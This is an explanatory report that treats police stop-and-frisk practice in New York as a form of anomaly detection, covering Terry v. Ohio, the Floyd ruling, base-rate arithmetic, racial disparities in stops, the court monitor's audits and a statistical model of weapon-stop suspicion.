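# Anomaly detection in police stops: stop-and-frisk, predictive policing and racial disparities in who is flagged

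## How is choosing whom to stop a form of anomaly detection?

In the United States, a police officer who has grounds to suspect a crime may briefly detain, or stop, someone in the street without a warrant or enough evidence for an arrest. An officer who also suspects that the person is armed may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing for weapons. Police departments made stop-and-frisk an organised tactic in the 1960s, and the best-documented example comes from New York City. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, Judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) counted 4.4 million stops there between January 2004 and June 2012, more than 80% of them of black or Hispanic people, and ruled that the city's practice violated the Constitution.

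Police forces now also select with software. Some programs forecast where crime will happen, and some rank named people by risk. Others search records, such as those of car journeys or bank payments, for the ones that differ most from the rest. Computer scientists call this last technique anomaly detection or outlier detection, and banks use it to find card fraud.

Choosing whom to stop resembles anomaly detection because most people who pass an officer have done nothing and the officer cannot see guilt directly, so the officer notices whatever is out of the ordinary. How close the resemblance is matters for the argument about race, because a method that looks for the unusual will keep finding people who are unusual in ways unrelated to crime.

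### What the law requires of an officer

The legal standard goes back to October 31, 1963, when Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with 39 years in the police, noticed two men on a street corner. He had never seen them before and could not say exactly what had drawn his attention. LibreTexts' *Terry v. Ohio (1968)*, a student edition of the Supreme Court opinion that followed, quotes his court testimony that "they didn't look right to me at the time."

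McFadden watched the two men take turns walking past the same shop window, looking in, walking on, then turning back and looking in again. They made about a dozen trips in all and talked between them. After ten or twelve minutes, McFadden thought they were planning a robbery. He followed them, approached them and a third man they had met, and asked for their names. They mumbled a reply, and he patted down John Terry's overcoat, where he felt a pistol. The second man, Richard Chilton, also had a revolver, and the third man was unarmed.

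The Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold Terry's conviction for carrying a concealed weapon. In *Terry v. Ohio*, Chief Justice Earl Warren (1968) accepted that McFadden had seized Terry, since any officer who restrains a person's freedom to walk away has seized that person, and that the pat-down was a search. Both therefore came under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Warren did not require probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest, but he did require more than a hunch. The officer had to have "specific and articulable facts" which, with rational inferences from them, justified the intrusion. The frisk needed its own justification, a reason to believe that the person was armed and dangerous, and it could go no further than a search for weapons. Later judgments called this standard reasonable suspicion. *Precinct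 or Prejudice*, a statistical study of New York's stops by Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), places it below probable cause and above a mere hunch.

McFadden's reasoning had two steps, and only the second satisfies the law. First the men looked wrong to him, and then their behaviour came to resemble a pattern he knew, that of robbers studying a target. Warren conceded that each act was perhaps innocent in itself. His holding starts from "unusual conduct", but that conduct has to lead the officer to conclude that crime may be afoot. Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, doubted that this limit would hold and warned of police who could pick a man up whenever they "do not like the cut of his jib".

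Warren also acknowledged that the courts' main sanction, excluding evidence that police obtained unlawfully, has no force when the police do not mean to prosecute, and that it would not stop the "wholesale harassment" of which minority groups complained. When officers search someone, find nothing and let them go, the case rarely comes before a judge, so the courts mostly see stops that turned up evidence.

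### The reasons on New York's form

A New York officer who made a stop had to fill in a form, the UF-250, largely by ticking boxes. Goel and colleagues list ten boxes for the main circumstances of the stop and ten for additional ones. Some describe a match with a known kind of crime, such as fitting a description, seeming to case a location, acting as a lookout or appearing to deal drugs. Others describe a departure from how people ordinarily look or move, such as furtive movements, a suspicious bulge, an evasive response or a change of direction. A few, including "high crime area" and time of day, describe only the setting. The NYPD's written procedure, *Stop And Frisk* (2013), has the same mixture, with grounds for suspicion that range from demeanour, gait and bulges in clothing to the hour and the particular streets.

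Officers relied on the vaguer boxes. Scheindlin found that between 2004 and 2009, excluding stops that began with a radio call, they ticked "high crime area" on 55% of forms and "furtive movements" on 42%. They ticked the box for a suspicious bulge on about 10%. Only 13% of stops were based on a match with a specific suspect description.

Two officers explained at trial what they took "furtive" to mean. One officer's examples included changing direction, fidgeting, looking over a shoulder, adjusting a belt, stuttering, and "making a movement that is not regular". The other described someone on a bench outside a building who bends down and quickly stands up again.

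"Not regular" comes close to a definition of an outlier, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding what counts as regular. On the street the officer decides, and nobody writes the standard down. From 2010 to mid-2012 officers ticked the furtive box in 48% of their stops of black people and 40% of their stops of white people. Scheindlin saw no evidence that black people's movements were objectively more furtive, and suggested that unconscious bias could help explain the gap.

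The boxes officers ticked most often did not point to crime either. Stops were 22% more likely to end in arrest when the officer had not ticked "high crime area", and 18% more likely when the officer had not ticked "furtive movements". Perhaps officers ticked those boxes when they had little else to go on. They ticked "high crime area" on about 55% of forms in high-crime and low-crime precincts alike, and one officer testified that a crime pattern had covered the whole borough of Queens. Another ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms in one quarter of 2009. In *Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data*, Goel, Perelman and colleagues (2017) observe that an officer with a little imagination can almost always find a reason that looks legitimate, although having to give reasons should make it harder to stop someone out of prejudice.

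The NYPD removed the three most criticised boxes from its stop form in 2016. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights (CCR), whose lawyers brought the *Floyd* case, the new form drops "furtive movements", "suspicious bulge" and "high crime area" and requires officers to explain the stop in their own words. Newsday's *NYPD's new stop-and-frisk forms require officers to explain motives* quotes Peter Zimroth, the court's monitor, telling the judge that officers would have to describe the movements that made them suspicious. A blank stop form from neighbouring Nassau County, published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2021), also lists furtive movements, a suspicious bulge and an area with a high incidence of the offence.

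### What an outlier detector looks for

Statisticians have no broadly accepted definition of an anomaly, as Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) point out in *When lookout sees crackle*, but they keep returning to one that Douglas Hawkins gave in 1980. He defined an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from the others "as to arouse suspicion it was generated by a different mechanism". McFadden's reasoning on the corner was similar, in that he saw something depart from the norm and suspected a hidden cause.

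Hyndman and colleagues turn the idea into a test. Let f be a probability density, a function that gives how common each kind of record is. A record y is anomalous if

Pr( f(Y) ≤ f(y) ) < α

where Y is a record drawn at random from the same population and α is a threshold that the analyst chooses. In words: work out how often chance alone would produce a record at least as rare as this one, and flag it if the answer falls below, say, 1%.

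That formula includes neither guilt nor any examples of guilty people. Because of the threshold, the algorithm should flag a share α of the data even if they contain no anomalies, according to the paper that proposes it. With α at 1%, it would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 law-abiding drivers as anomalies. Other detectors give each record an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is, and return a fixed number of the highest-scoring records. *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) mentions that this number may depend on how much staff time is available to examine the cases.

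*SNAD* (2026), a project that searches large sky surveys for rare objects, uses "outlier" for anything the software scores as unusual and "anomaly" only for objects of scientific interest. Some outliers are just artefacts or wrongly classified catalogue entries, and these false alarms waste some of an astronomer's time. Police need the unusual to be criminal often enough to justify the stops, and nothing in the method ensures this. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) write in *FAIROD* that analysts use detectors to spot rare cases "with the hope that outlierness reflects riskiness". McFadden could keep watching until the odd behaviour turned into something he recognised. A detector shows only that something is unusual, and whoever receives the flag has to judge whether it suggests a crime.

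What counts as normal depends on context. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) gives the example of a temperature of 37°C, which may be normal in summer and an outlier in winter. Similarly, pacing in front of a shop may be ordinary at 2:30 p.m. and unusual at 2:30 a.m. This is a reasonable argument for including boxes such as time of day and high crime area on stop forms, but it does not hold when the context is an entire borough.

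### Four ways of selecting

Much of what people call predictive policing is not anomaly detection, and the difference lies mainly in what records the method learns from.

As the UF-250 boxes show, an officer's judgement combines a sense of what is out of place with recognition of known criminal behaviour. Officers don't start from a dataset, but their stops produce a labelled one, because each stop either finds something or doesn't, and the form had a place to record the result. In New York those results seem to have had little effect on officers' judgement. The share of forms with "furtive movements" ticked rose to nearly 60% in 2009, even though stops with that box ticked were less likely to end in arrest.

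Police use place-based forecasts to predict where they will record crime and to direct patrols there. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how the fairness of such systems changes over time, uses a model that estimates the next day's crime intensity for each cell on a map, with past crime incidents as labels. Extra officers then go to the 50 cells with the highest estimates. This method identifies places where past patterns are expected to continue, which is nearly the opposite of detecting anomalies.

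A person-based score ranks named individuals by their predicted involvement in crime, usually from past arrests and similar events, so it too relies on labelled records. So do statistical models that score individual stops. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel and colleagues fitted such a model to 301,513 stops for suspected weapon possession in which they knew whether the officer had found a weapon.

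Outlier detection on behaviour is the only way of choosing whom to stop that is anomaly detection in the strict sense. It compares each person's or vehicle's record with everyone else's and flags the most unusual. It usually works without labels, because examples of true outliers are hard to find.

Officers, not a detection algorithm, chose whom to stop in New York's programme, and they made 78% of the stops on their own initiative rather than in answer to a radio call. Readers of the computer science literature on fair outlier detection may get a different impression, because it cites the city as a motivating example. Deepak P and Abraham write only that AI is "likely used in proactive policing" to pick people for stop-and-frisk checks, then mention patterns of racial prejudice in such settings, with a footnote to New York's stop data. Shekhar and colleagues offer a hypothetical in which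 agencies "might employ" automated surveillance to spot people for frisking. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, call the technique perhaps the most controversial in data analysis because it singles out individuals for "intervention, policing, and investigation", but they test it on photographs of well-known people. New York's records are direct evidence of how officers behaved when they looked for what was out of place, but they are evidence about detectors only by analogy.

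### What happens when offenders are rare

Arithmetic alone can show one part of the analogy. Suppose 100,000 cars pass along a motorway and 100 of them carry contraband. The base rate, the share of the group that has what police are looking for, is 0.1%. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the cars with contraband and 5% of those without. It flags 90 cars with contraband and 4,995 without, or 5,085 in all. Its flag rate, the share of the group it flags, is 5.1%. Its hit rate, the share of flagged cars that carry contraband, is only 1.8% (90 out of 5,085).

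In general, with base rate b, a share c of offenders caught and a share w of innocent people wrongly flagged:

hit rate = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Even if the detector caught all 100 cars carrying contraband, its hit rate would still be under 2%. Reducing false flags would help much more. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent car in 1,100. If contraband were ten times as common, the hit rate would rise to about 15%.

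Shekhar and colleagues say that a detector's hit rate must at least exceed the base rate, since otherwise police might as well pull cars over at random. This detector's hit rate is almost 18 times the base rate, but more than 98 of every 100 drivers it picks out have no contraband. New York's officers, with no detector, found a weapon after 1.5% of their frisks. It is unknown whether that beat chance, because nobody frisked a random sample of pedestrians to learn the base rate. Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. Scheindlin thought that even the 12% of stops that led to an arrest or summons overstated the officers' success, since some of those arrests and summonses had nothing to do with the original suspicion.

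Suppose the same 100,000 cars include 80,000 with drivers from group A and 20,000 with drivers from group B, and both groups have a base rate of 0.1%. If the detector catches 90% of offenders in each group but wrongly flags 4% of innocent drivers in A and 9% in B, it still flags 5,085 cars in total. The flag rate is 4.1% for A and 9.1% for B, and the hit rate is 2.2% for A and 1.0% for B. The detector therefore violates statistical parity, the requirement that every group have the same flag rate. Livanos and Davidson measure such gaps by dividing the higher flag rate by the lower, which is 2.2 in this example.

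Different rates of offending could not produce a gap like that. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of innocent drivers in both groups, and drivers in B carried contraband twice as often as drivers in A, the flag rates would be 5.1% for A and 5.2% for B. When offenders are this rare, nearly all flags are false, and false flags account for nearly all of any large difference between groups.

This can happen even if the detector has no data on race, because it may have a proxy, a feature that carries information about race. Shekhar and colleagues give zip code as an example, and Deepak P and Abraham mention location, income and occupation. If most of group B live in a few districts and drive routes that few others take, their ordinary journeys will look unusual.

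If police were already stopping drivers from B at 2.2 times the rate for A, the detector reproduces the disparity in the records, but if the old ratio was 1.5, it amplifies it. Amplification can also build up over time through a feedback loop. *FairSense* describes one in place-based forecasting, where a brief rise in crime or a mistaken prediction brings more police to an area, they discover more crime there, and the new records raise the next prediction. Shekhar and colleagues describe how outlier detection could start the same loop. Human reviewers' findings on the flagged cases can become labelled examples for a later model, which would then have the most recorded offences for the group that the detector flagged too often.

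## Whom did the New York police stop, and what did they find?

New York's police recorded 97,296 stops in 2002, seven times as many in 2011 (685,724), and 8,947 in 2021. The number then rose to 25,386 in 2024 and 26,405 in 2025. The counts up to 2024 are from NYCLU's *Stop-and-Frisk Data*, which uses the department's annual reports. The 2025 total is from *A year of data reveals continuing racial disparities in NYPD encounters*, an article in the Brooklyn newspaper Red Hook Star-Revue.

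| Year | Recorded stops | Black | Hispanic | White | No arrest or summons | Stops per black resident ÷ stops per white resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 160,851 | 48% | 28% | 11% | 87% | 6 |
| 2011 | 685,724 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 88% | 8 |
| 2014 | 45,787 | 53% | 27% | 12% | 82% | 6 |
| 2021 | 8,947 | 60% | 27% | 8% | 61% | 11 |
| 2024 | 25,386 | 58% | 30% | 5% | 69% | 15 |

The percentages here are shares of all recorded stops. NYCLU's percentages are sometimes a little higher (60% black in 2024, compared with 58% here), probably because it leaves out stops with no race on the form. The last column uses population shares from NYCLU's *A Closer Look at Stop-and-Frisk in NYC*, which lists New Yorkers as 23% black, 29% Hispanic and 33% white.

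On these figures, the racial disparities have grown, although NYCLU describes them as consistent from year to year. Per resident, officers stopped black New Yorkers about eight times as often as white New Yorkers in 2011 and about fifteen times as often in 2024. The calculation uses the same population shares for every year, so changes in the city's make-up could shift the ratios a little, but they rose mainly because recorded stops of white people fell from 61,805 in 2011 to 1,367 in 2024. The ratios don't establish whether officers discriminated, because officers do not meet residents at random.

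The racial disparity also varies between neighbourhoods. Since July 2024 a city law, the How Many Stops Act, has required the police to report two kinds of lower-level encounter, in which the person is free to leave, as well as stops. In *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*, the Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, found that police approached people more often in precincts with more black residents, but that the gap between black and white people was widest in precincts with more white residents. In the 76th Precinct, which includes Red Hook, the Star-Revue counted 28,308 encounters of the lowest level in 2025. Black people make up about 12% of the precinct's residents, but 38% of those encounters and about half of its 172 stops. This pattern is consistent with officers noticing people who look out of place, but a precinct's residents are a poor guide to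 who is on its streets, since many people only work there or pass through.

Young people were stopped at the highest rates. From 2003 to 2024, officers made 2,136 stops for every 1,000 residents aged 15 to 17, compared with 904 for every 1,000 aged 25 to 34. The NYCLU also reports that black New Yorkers aged 18 to 24 were stopped four times each on average. It seems to have divided 20 years of stops, more than 900,000, by the roughly 225,000 people in that group at any one time. But a person is in the group for only seven years, and would have been stopped about 1.4 times on average over those years.

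### Fewer stops, more hits

In 2011 officers made no arrest and issued no summons in 605,328 stops, 88% of the total. By 2021 that share had fallen to 61%. If an arrest or summons counts as a hit, the hit rate rose from 12% to 39%.

One possible reason is that officers who make fewer stops choose better. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) set out the economic reasoning in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*. If officers approach the most suspicious people first, each extra stop is less likely to find something than the one before, so the hit rate falls as stops increase. The hit rate doesn't change with the number of stops if officers choose more or less at random.

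New York's counts from 2003 to 2011 look like the random case, since stops more than quadrupled while the hit rate hardly moved, from 13% to 12%. The counts from 2021 to 2024 look more like the selective case. The yearly total rose by 16,439 stops, but the number ending in an arrest or summons rose by only 26% as much, well below the 39% hit rate of 2021. The earlier fall in stops also had a downside, at least by this measure, because the number that ended in an arrest or summons dropped by 96%, from about 80,400 in 2011 to about 3,500 in 2021.

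The mix of stops has also changed. In the years that *Floyd* covered, officers made 78% of stops on their own initiative. Mylan Denerstein, the lawyer who now oversees the department for the court, puts the recent share at nearly half in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026). An officer answering a 911 call usually has a reported crime to go on, and stops that follow these calls lead to arrest far more often. The change in mix may therefore explain some of the rise in the hit rate, without any improvement in officers' judgement.

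### Impact zones and crime

Commanders decided where many of the stops took place. Under a programme called Operation Impact, they designated high-crime areas as impact zones, sent extra officers there and encouraged them to make stops. Commanders rather than software chose the zones, but the principle was the same as in a place-based forecast.

MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016), in *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests in New York City*, tested how the zones affected crime between 2004 and 2012. They compared the change in reported crime in census block groups (small clusters of city blocks) that became part of a zone with the change in block groups of the same precinct outside the zones. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed crime across the whole precinct at once. Total reported crime fell in the zones relative to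 the comparison block groups, as did robberies, assaults, burglaries and violent felonies.

The extra police probably helped reduce crime, but the stops themselves seem to have contributed little. Only extra stops based on strong signs of criminal behaviour, of the kind that could amount to probable cause, were associated with less crime. Most of the extra stops were based on vaguer signs of suspicious behaviour and had no measurable effect.

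Even the first half of that conclusion needs caution. Commanders chose places where crime was high, and crime at a peak tends to come down anyway. Offenders who moved a few streets away would have raised crime in the comparison blocks, making the zones look more effective than they were. Fagan was also the plaintiffs' statistical expert in *Floyd*.

Between 2011 and 2016, recorded stops in New York fell by 98% and crime did not surge; murders fell from 515 to 335. Much else changed in those years, so this does not prove that stops had no effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that mass stops were holding crime down. Abrams and Goonetilleke find little good evidence either way on whether stops reduce crime, and most of the studies look at a single place.

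### The case against the city

David Floyd and other men whom the police had stopped sued the city in 2008. They claimed that officers routinely stopped and frisked people without reasonable suspicion, violating the Fourth Amendment, and chose whom to stop based on race, violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Because they were suing the city and not individual officers, they also had to show that the practice was widespread and that senior officials had adopted it or knowingly let it continue.

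Fagan analysed the forms from 4.4 million stops. For the Fourth Amendment claim, he classified the stops by whether the reasons officers had ticked could amount to reasonable suspicion. On this evidence, Scheindlin found that at least 200,000 stops, under 5% of the total, had no lawful basis. She thought the real number was far higher, because the forms contain only the officer's account and ticking a couple of boxes could make an unlawful stop look lawful. Officers also became less likely to name a specific suspected crime, leaving it out on 1% of forms in 2004 and 36% in 2009.

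To test the claim about race, Fagan used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He found that police made more stops in areas with more black and Hispanic residents, even after he allowed for the local crime rate. Within the same area, officers were also more likely to stop black and Hispanic people than white people. Yet the odds that a stop would lead to an arrest or summons were 8% lower when the person was black. The city's experts replied that he should have compared the people stopped with descriptions of crime suspects, and much of the argument about discrimination depends on which comparison is used.

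Scheindlin ruled for the plaintiffs on both claims on August 12, 2013. She concluded that the city had a policy of indirect racial profiling. Commanders told officers to stop "the right people", meaning people who resembled local crime suspects. In practice, these were mostly young black and Hispanic men. She appointed an independent monitor. According to the NYPD Monitor (2024), the court also required officers to complete a report for every stop.

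Bill de Blasio, who won the mayoral election in November 2013 on a promise to end the stop-and-frisk era, dropped the city's appeal in January 2014. Recorded stops were already falling steeply, from 532,911 in 2012, the year before the ruling, to 191,851 in 2013.

### What the monitor's audits find

Thirteen years after the ruling, the monitor is still in place. Each month Denerstein's team draws 100 stop reports at random from those the department's auditors have checked. Two reviewers separately read each report and watch the body-camera video. A deputy settles disagreements, and the NYPD can contest the result before it becomes final.

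*Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) covers 405 stops from the last quarter of 2025, the usual 300 plus 55 by one specialised unit and 50 in public housing. The reviewers judged 91% of the stops, 76% of the frisks and 75% of the searches lawful. (A search goes further than a frisk, for instance into pockets or bags, and normally requires probable cause.) The results depended heavily on how the stop began.

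| How the stop began | Stops | Lawful stops | Lawful frisks | Lawful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio call (911 or 311) | 218 | 95% | 88% of 86 | 84% of 128 |
| Complainant or witness, in person | 31 | 100% | 100% of 9 | 93% of 14 |
| Officer's own observation | 156 | 83% | 63% of 104 | 57% of 74 |

The samples are small. With 104 frisks, the margin of error on the 63% is about nine percentage points either way, and the witness row has too few cases to support much of a conclusion about frisks. But the gap between radio calls and officers' own observations is large, and it also appeared a year earlier. Self-initiated stops, which rest on the officer's own observation, come closest to anomaly detection. In the first half of 2025, their figures were 79% of stops, 64% of frisks and 53% of searches.

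Denerstein also reports that in the same quarter 38% of lawful stops ended in an arrest, against 5% of unlawful ones. Part of that gap comes from the mix of stops, since half of the lawful radio-call stops led to an arrest. Among self-initiated stops, the figures were 18% for lawful stops and 8% for unlawful ones, and the 8% represents about two arrests in 27 stops. The reviewers would also usually have seen on the video how each stop ended, which may have influenced their judgement of how it began. The pattern supports Denerstein's view that obeying the law and catching offenders go together, but less strongly than the 38% and 5% suggest.

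### The specialised units

The worst results come from units that the NYPD set up in 2022 to police proactively. Neighborhood Safety Teams were meant to take illegal guns off the street in 34 high-crime commands. Public Safety Teams had a similar job in every command until the department disbanded them in November 2025. Community Response Teams started with nuisances such as illegal mopeds and moved on to street stops. Their officers drive unmarked cars and mostly choose for themselves whom to stop.

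*Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) compares 603 of these units' stops in 2025 with 897 by other officers. Reviewers judged 83% of the units' stops lawful, against 94% of the other officers' stops. The figures were 69% and 83% for frisks, and 62% and 79% for searches. Arrests followed 21% of the units' stops and 44% of the other officers' stops. Among self-initiated stops alone, the arrest rates were 14% and 24%. Of the 603 people the units stopped, 401 were black, 150 Hispanic and 28 white.

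Guns were the main reason for the units, and the sample includes 365 self-initiated stops for suspected weapon possession. Officers made a weapons arrest in 29 of them, or 8%. They frisked 330 people in such encounters and made weapons arrests after 22 of the frisks, or just under 7%. That is higher than the 1.5% of frisks that turned up a weapon in the *Floyd* years, although the first figure counts arrests and the second counts weapons found.

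The wording of the reports is itself suspicious. On January 7, 2025, one Public Safety Team in the Bronx stopped two men 18 minutes apart. Different officers wrote the reports, yet both described a dense "straight edge object" at least three inches long, which the officer took for the slide or barrel of a gun. The first man had no weapon, and the second had a toy pistol. In November, a safety team in Brooklyn twice in four days reported a rectangular bulge that resembled a firearm, and officers found nothing in either frisk.

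Since the department dropped the "suspicious bulge" box from its form, some officers seem to write a stock paragraph about a bulge instead. Denerstein's reviewers accept what the report describes unless the video clearly contradicts it, so the audit can count an unjustified stop as lawful because of stock wording. The true rate of lawful stops may well be lower than the published rate.

Supervisors rarely catch unlawful stops. In the last quarter of 2025, officers' immediate superiors judged 2% of the audited stops unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 9% to be. The department's own auditors now reach findings much closer to the monitor's. Over four quarters they identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches, but the department formally disciplined officers in only eight cases. Until March 2026, the auditors also overlooked the citywide Community Response Team, whose stops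 they should have been checking since March 2023.

For *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York, had retired judges review camera footage from spring 2022. The judges found that 46% of the stops officers initiated themselves were unconstitutional. The researchers also tested whether black and Hispanic people were more likely than others in similar situations to be stopped unconstitutionally, but the result was inconclusive.

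### Stops without a report

All the counts so far depend on officers filing a report. ISLG found that officers filed no report for 23% of the people stopped in encounters the officers themselves had classed as stops. The monitor's team watches camera footage and checks whether each stop it finds has a report. In the last quarter of 2025 it found 38 stops, and 7 of them (18%) had no report, compared with 27% a year earlier. With so few stops, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 33%, so that quarter alone cannot establish an improvement.

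Officers failed to report more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18%, according to a corrected report that the NYPD Monitor published in October 2026. The share in the audit sample was 26%, but the sample contained a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter, regardless of how common that category was. The corrected report reweights the sample to match the city's actual mix. *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026) gives almost 10,000 unreported stops, which is close to what the unweighted 26% would imply for the whole city.

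Better paperwork probably accounts for some of the growth in recorded stops since 2022. After reweighting, the monitor estimates that officers reported 60% of their stops in 2022 and 82% in 2024. If those rates are right, officers made about 25,000 stops in 2022 and 31,000 in 2024, a rise of a little under a quarter, while recorded stops rose by two-thirds. Venkat (2025), in *NYPD Stop-and-Frisks Soared in 2024*, reports a 50% jump in 2024 alone.

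Missing reports could distort the hit rate too. An officer who makes an arrest has to file paperwork anyway, but one who finds nothing can leave without reporting the stop. If officers skip the form mostly after fruitless stops, the recorded hit rates of recent years are too high. No one knows whether the unreported stops have the same racial mix as the reported ones.

Software may help find them. In April, the NYPD Monitor (2026) submitted to the court a study in which researchers affiliated with Stanford applied machine learning to the language in camera recordings from 2022 to 2024. Their models could distinguish stops from encounters in which the person was free to leave.

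### The department's reply

A police spokesperson did not address the specific findings on the specialised units, but told the New York Amsterdam News that reported stops had fallen from over 680,000 in 2011 to under 30,000 in 2025 and that the department was continuing to work with the monitor. This is a fair response to the complaint about the number of stops, though not to the complaints about race or lawfulness. The black share of recorded stops is higher than in 2011, and about a quarter of frisks are still unlawful.

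The department can also point to ComplianceStat, a series of meetings at which commanders must account for unlawful and unreported stops. John Chell, the former chief who started it in 2024, told Newsday that he was fed up with supervisors "kicking the can down the road." It worked for a while in southern Brooklyn. By the third meeting, in March 2025, after the command had disciplined or moved officers with repeated failings, reviewers found missing paperwork in only 1% of encounters. But in January 2026 the department called the same command back because it was again failing to discipline officers who repeatedly broke the rules.

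The NYPD is also writing a plan to comply with the Fourteenth Amendment. It has hired Sharad Goel, co-author of the statistical study of New York's stops, as an adviser. One aim is to identify "outlier commands", the precincts and units that contribute most to racial disparities, and to examine why.

### New York beside other cities

Abrams and Goonetilleke collected records of more than eight million stops in 16 large American cities between 2019 and 2023. In 2019 New York recorded 4.65 pedestrian stops a day per million residents, San Diego 195 and Washington 312. The cities differ by at most a factor of three in crime and poverty, which is too little to explain the range. Part of the explanation may be that cities count different things as stops. New York's figure covers only stops on reasonable suspicion. If it included all 2.4 million encounters that officers recorded at every level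 in 2025, it would be nearly 800, well above Washington's.

Officers found a gun in at most 10% of frisks in every city, and in only 2% in San Diego in 2023. When frisks became less common between 2019 and 2023, the share that produced a gun rose in almost every city, as one would expect if officers first gave up the frisks they had the least reason to make. The share that produced any contraband, mostly drugs, hardly changed. Every city had substantial racial disparities, and in some places police frisked black people up to ten times as often as white people.

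Most police stops involve drivers, but New York supplied only pedestrian records, so it is missing from the comparison of vehicle stops. Nearly all the other cities stopped more vehicles than pedestrians. Philadelphia's police made 846 vehicle stops a day per million residents in 2019, more than ten times Chicago's rate. The legal threshold is lower for vehicle stops, since any traffic violation justifies one, and an officer may have only seconds to look at a passing car. Abrams and Goonetilleke therefore suggest that vehicle stops may be closer to random, with respect to finding contraband, than stops on a regular foot beat.

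## Can a statistical model judge suspicion better than officers did?

New York's stop forms make it possible to check officers' suspicions, because each form records what the officer claimed to know before the stop and what the stop turned up. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel and colleagues used the forms to estimate the chance that an officer would find a weapon in each stop. They then calculated how many weapons police would have found by making only the stops with the highest chances.

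The analysis covers the 760,502 stops, out of 2.9 million from 2008 to 2012, in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon. This was the most common suspicion on the forms and the easiest to check, because a weapon is either there or not, while an arrest depends partly on the officer's discretion.

### How the model works

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Goel and colleagues fitted it to 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010. They tested it on 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012, because a model can match old records closely and still predict new cases badly.

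They used only facts that the officer could have known just before the stop. These included the person's sex, race, build and approximate age, the precinct and the time, whether the stop took place in public housing or on public transport, how long the officer had been watching, whether a radio call had prompted the stop, and the reasons ticked on the form. The formula is

P(weapon) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = Σ αₖxₖ + Σ βₖₗxₖxₗ

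Each x is a number for one fact about the stop, such as 1 if the officer ticked "suspicious object" and 0 if not. Each α is the weight of a single fact, and each β is the weight of a pair of facts, so a suspicious object can count for more in one precinct than in another. With all the pairs, the model has 7,705 variables. The first part of the formula converts the total, z, into a probability. For example, a z of −3.5 gives about 3%.

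One input does not come from the form for the stop in question. The local hit rate is the share of weapon stops nearby in the previous year that found a weapon, with closer stops counting for more:

local hit rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/2)

Here y is 1 if an earlier stop found a weapon and 0 if not, and d is the distance to that stop in kilometres. The weight is 1 for an earlier stop at the same spot, 0.61 at one kilometre and 0.14 at two.

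The model ranked the later stops well, with an AUC of 83%. This means that if someone picks one stop where officers found a weapon and one where they didn't, the model gives the first a higher score 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model was also well calibrated, meaning that its percentages matched how often officers found weapons. In their 2017 article on policing and big data, Goel and colleagues give the example of 7,310 stops that the model scored at 5%. Officers found weapons in 367 of them, or 5%. Calibration matters for any statement that a stop had less than a 1% chance of success, because a model can rank stops well and still get all the percentages wrong.

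### How weak the suspicion was

Officers found a weapon in about 3% of the test stops. The model's estimated chance of finding one was below 1% in 43% of the stops and below 0.5% in 19%. The results differed sharply by race.

| Weapon stops, 2011–2012 | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer found a weapon | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Estimated chance below 1% | 49% | 34% | 19% |

Courts have never said what probability amounts to reasonable suspicion. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a 1% chance of carrying a weapon may be ten or more times the base rate among New Yorkers, but they consider 1% too lenient a standard. Their 2017 article applies the model to four of the plaintiffs in *Floyd*. Devin Almonor, a 13-year-old stopped in Harlem, had an estimated 3% chance of carrying a weapon, and Judge Scheindlin ruled his stop unreasonable. If 3% is too low, about 80% of the weapon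 stops in 2011 and 2012 lacked reasonable suspicion.

But a low chance of finding a weapon does not always make a stop unjustified. Another plaintiff, Nicholas Peart, scored only 1%, although the officers had a radio call, a witness report and a description that he matched. When a witness describes an armed man, police may have good reason to stop several people who match, and most of them will be unarmed. The scores are better evidence about the 288,158 stops as a group than about any single stop.

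### Race and place

Officers found weapons in stops of white people 4.5 times as often as in stops of black people, which suggests that they stopped black people on weaker evidence. Part of this gap is due to where officers made the stops. In public housing in Brownsville, a mostly black part of Brooklyn, they found a weapon in fewer than 1% of stops, compared with more than 30% on public transport in Midtown Manhattan. When Goel and colleagues compared white and black people stopped in the same precinct and type of place, the average ratio fell to 2.0.

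For a closer comparison, they took 178,742 stops of black people, changed the recorded race to white, left everything else as it was and used the model to recalculate the chance of a weapon. The average rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. White people stopped in the same recorded circumstances would therefore have been about one and a half times as likely to have a weapon, which suggests that officers demanded more evidence before stopping white people.

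Where a stop took place often mattered more than the person's race. Among the 42,941 stops of black people in public housing, the hit rate was 1%. The estimated rate would have been 1.3% had they been white, but 2% had they been black and stopped on the street in the same precinct. A lower bar for stops in public housing therefore affected black people heavily, even where officers there treated everyone alike.

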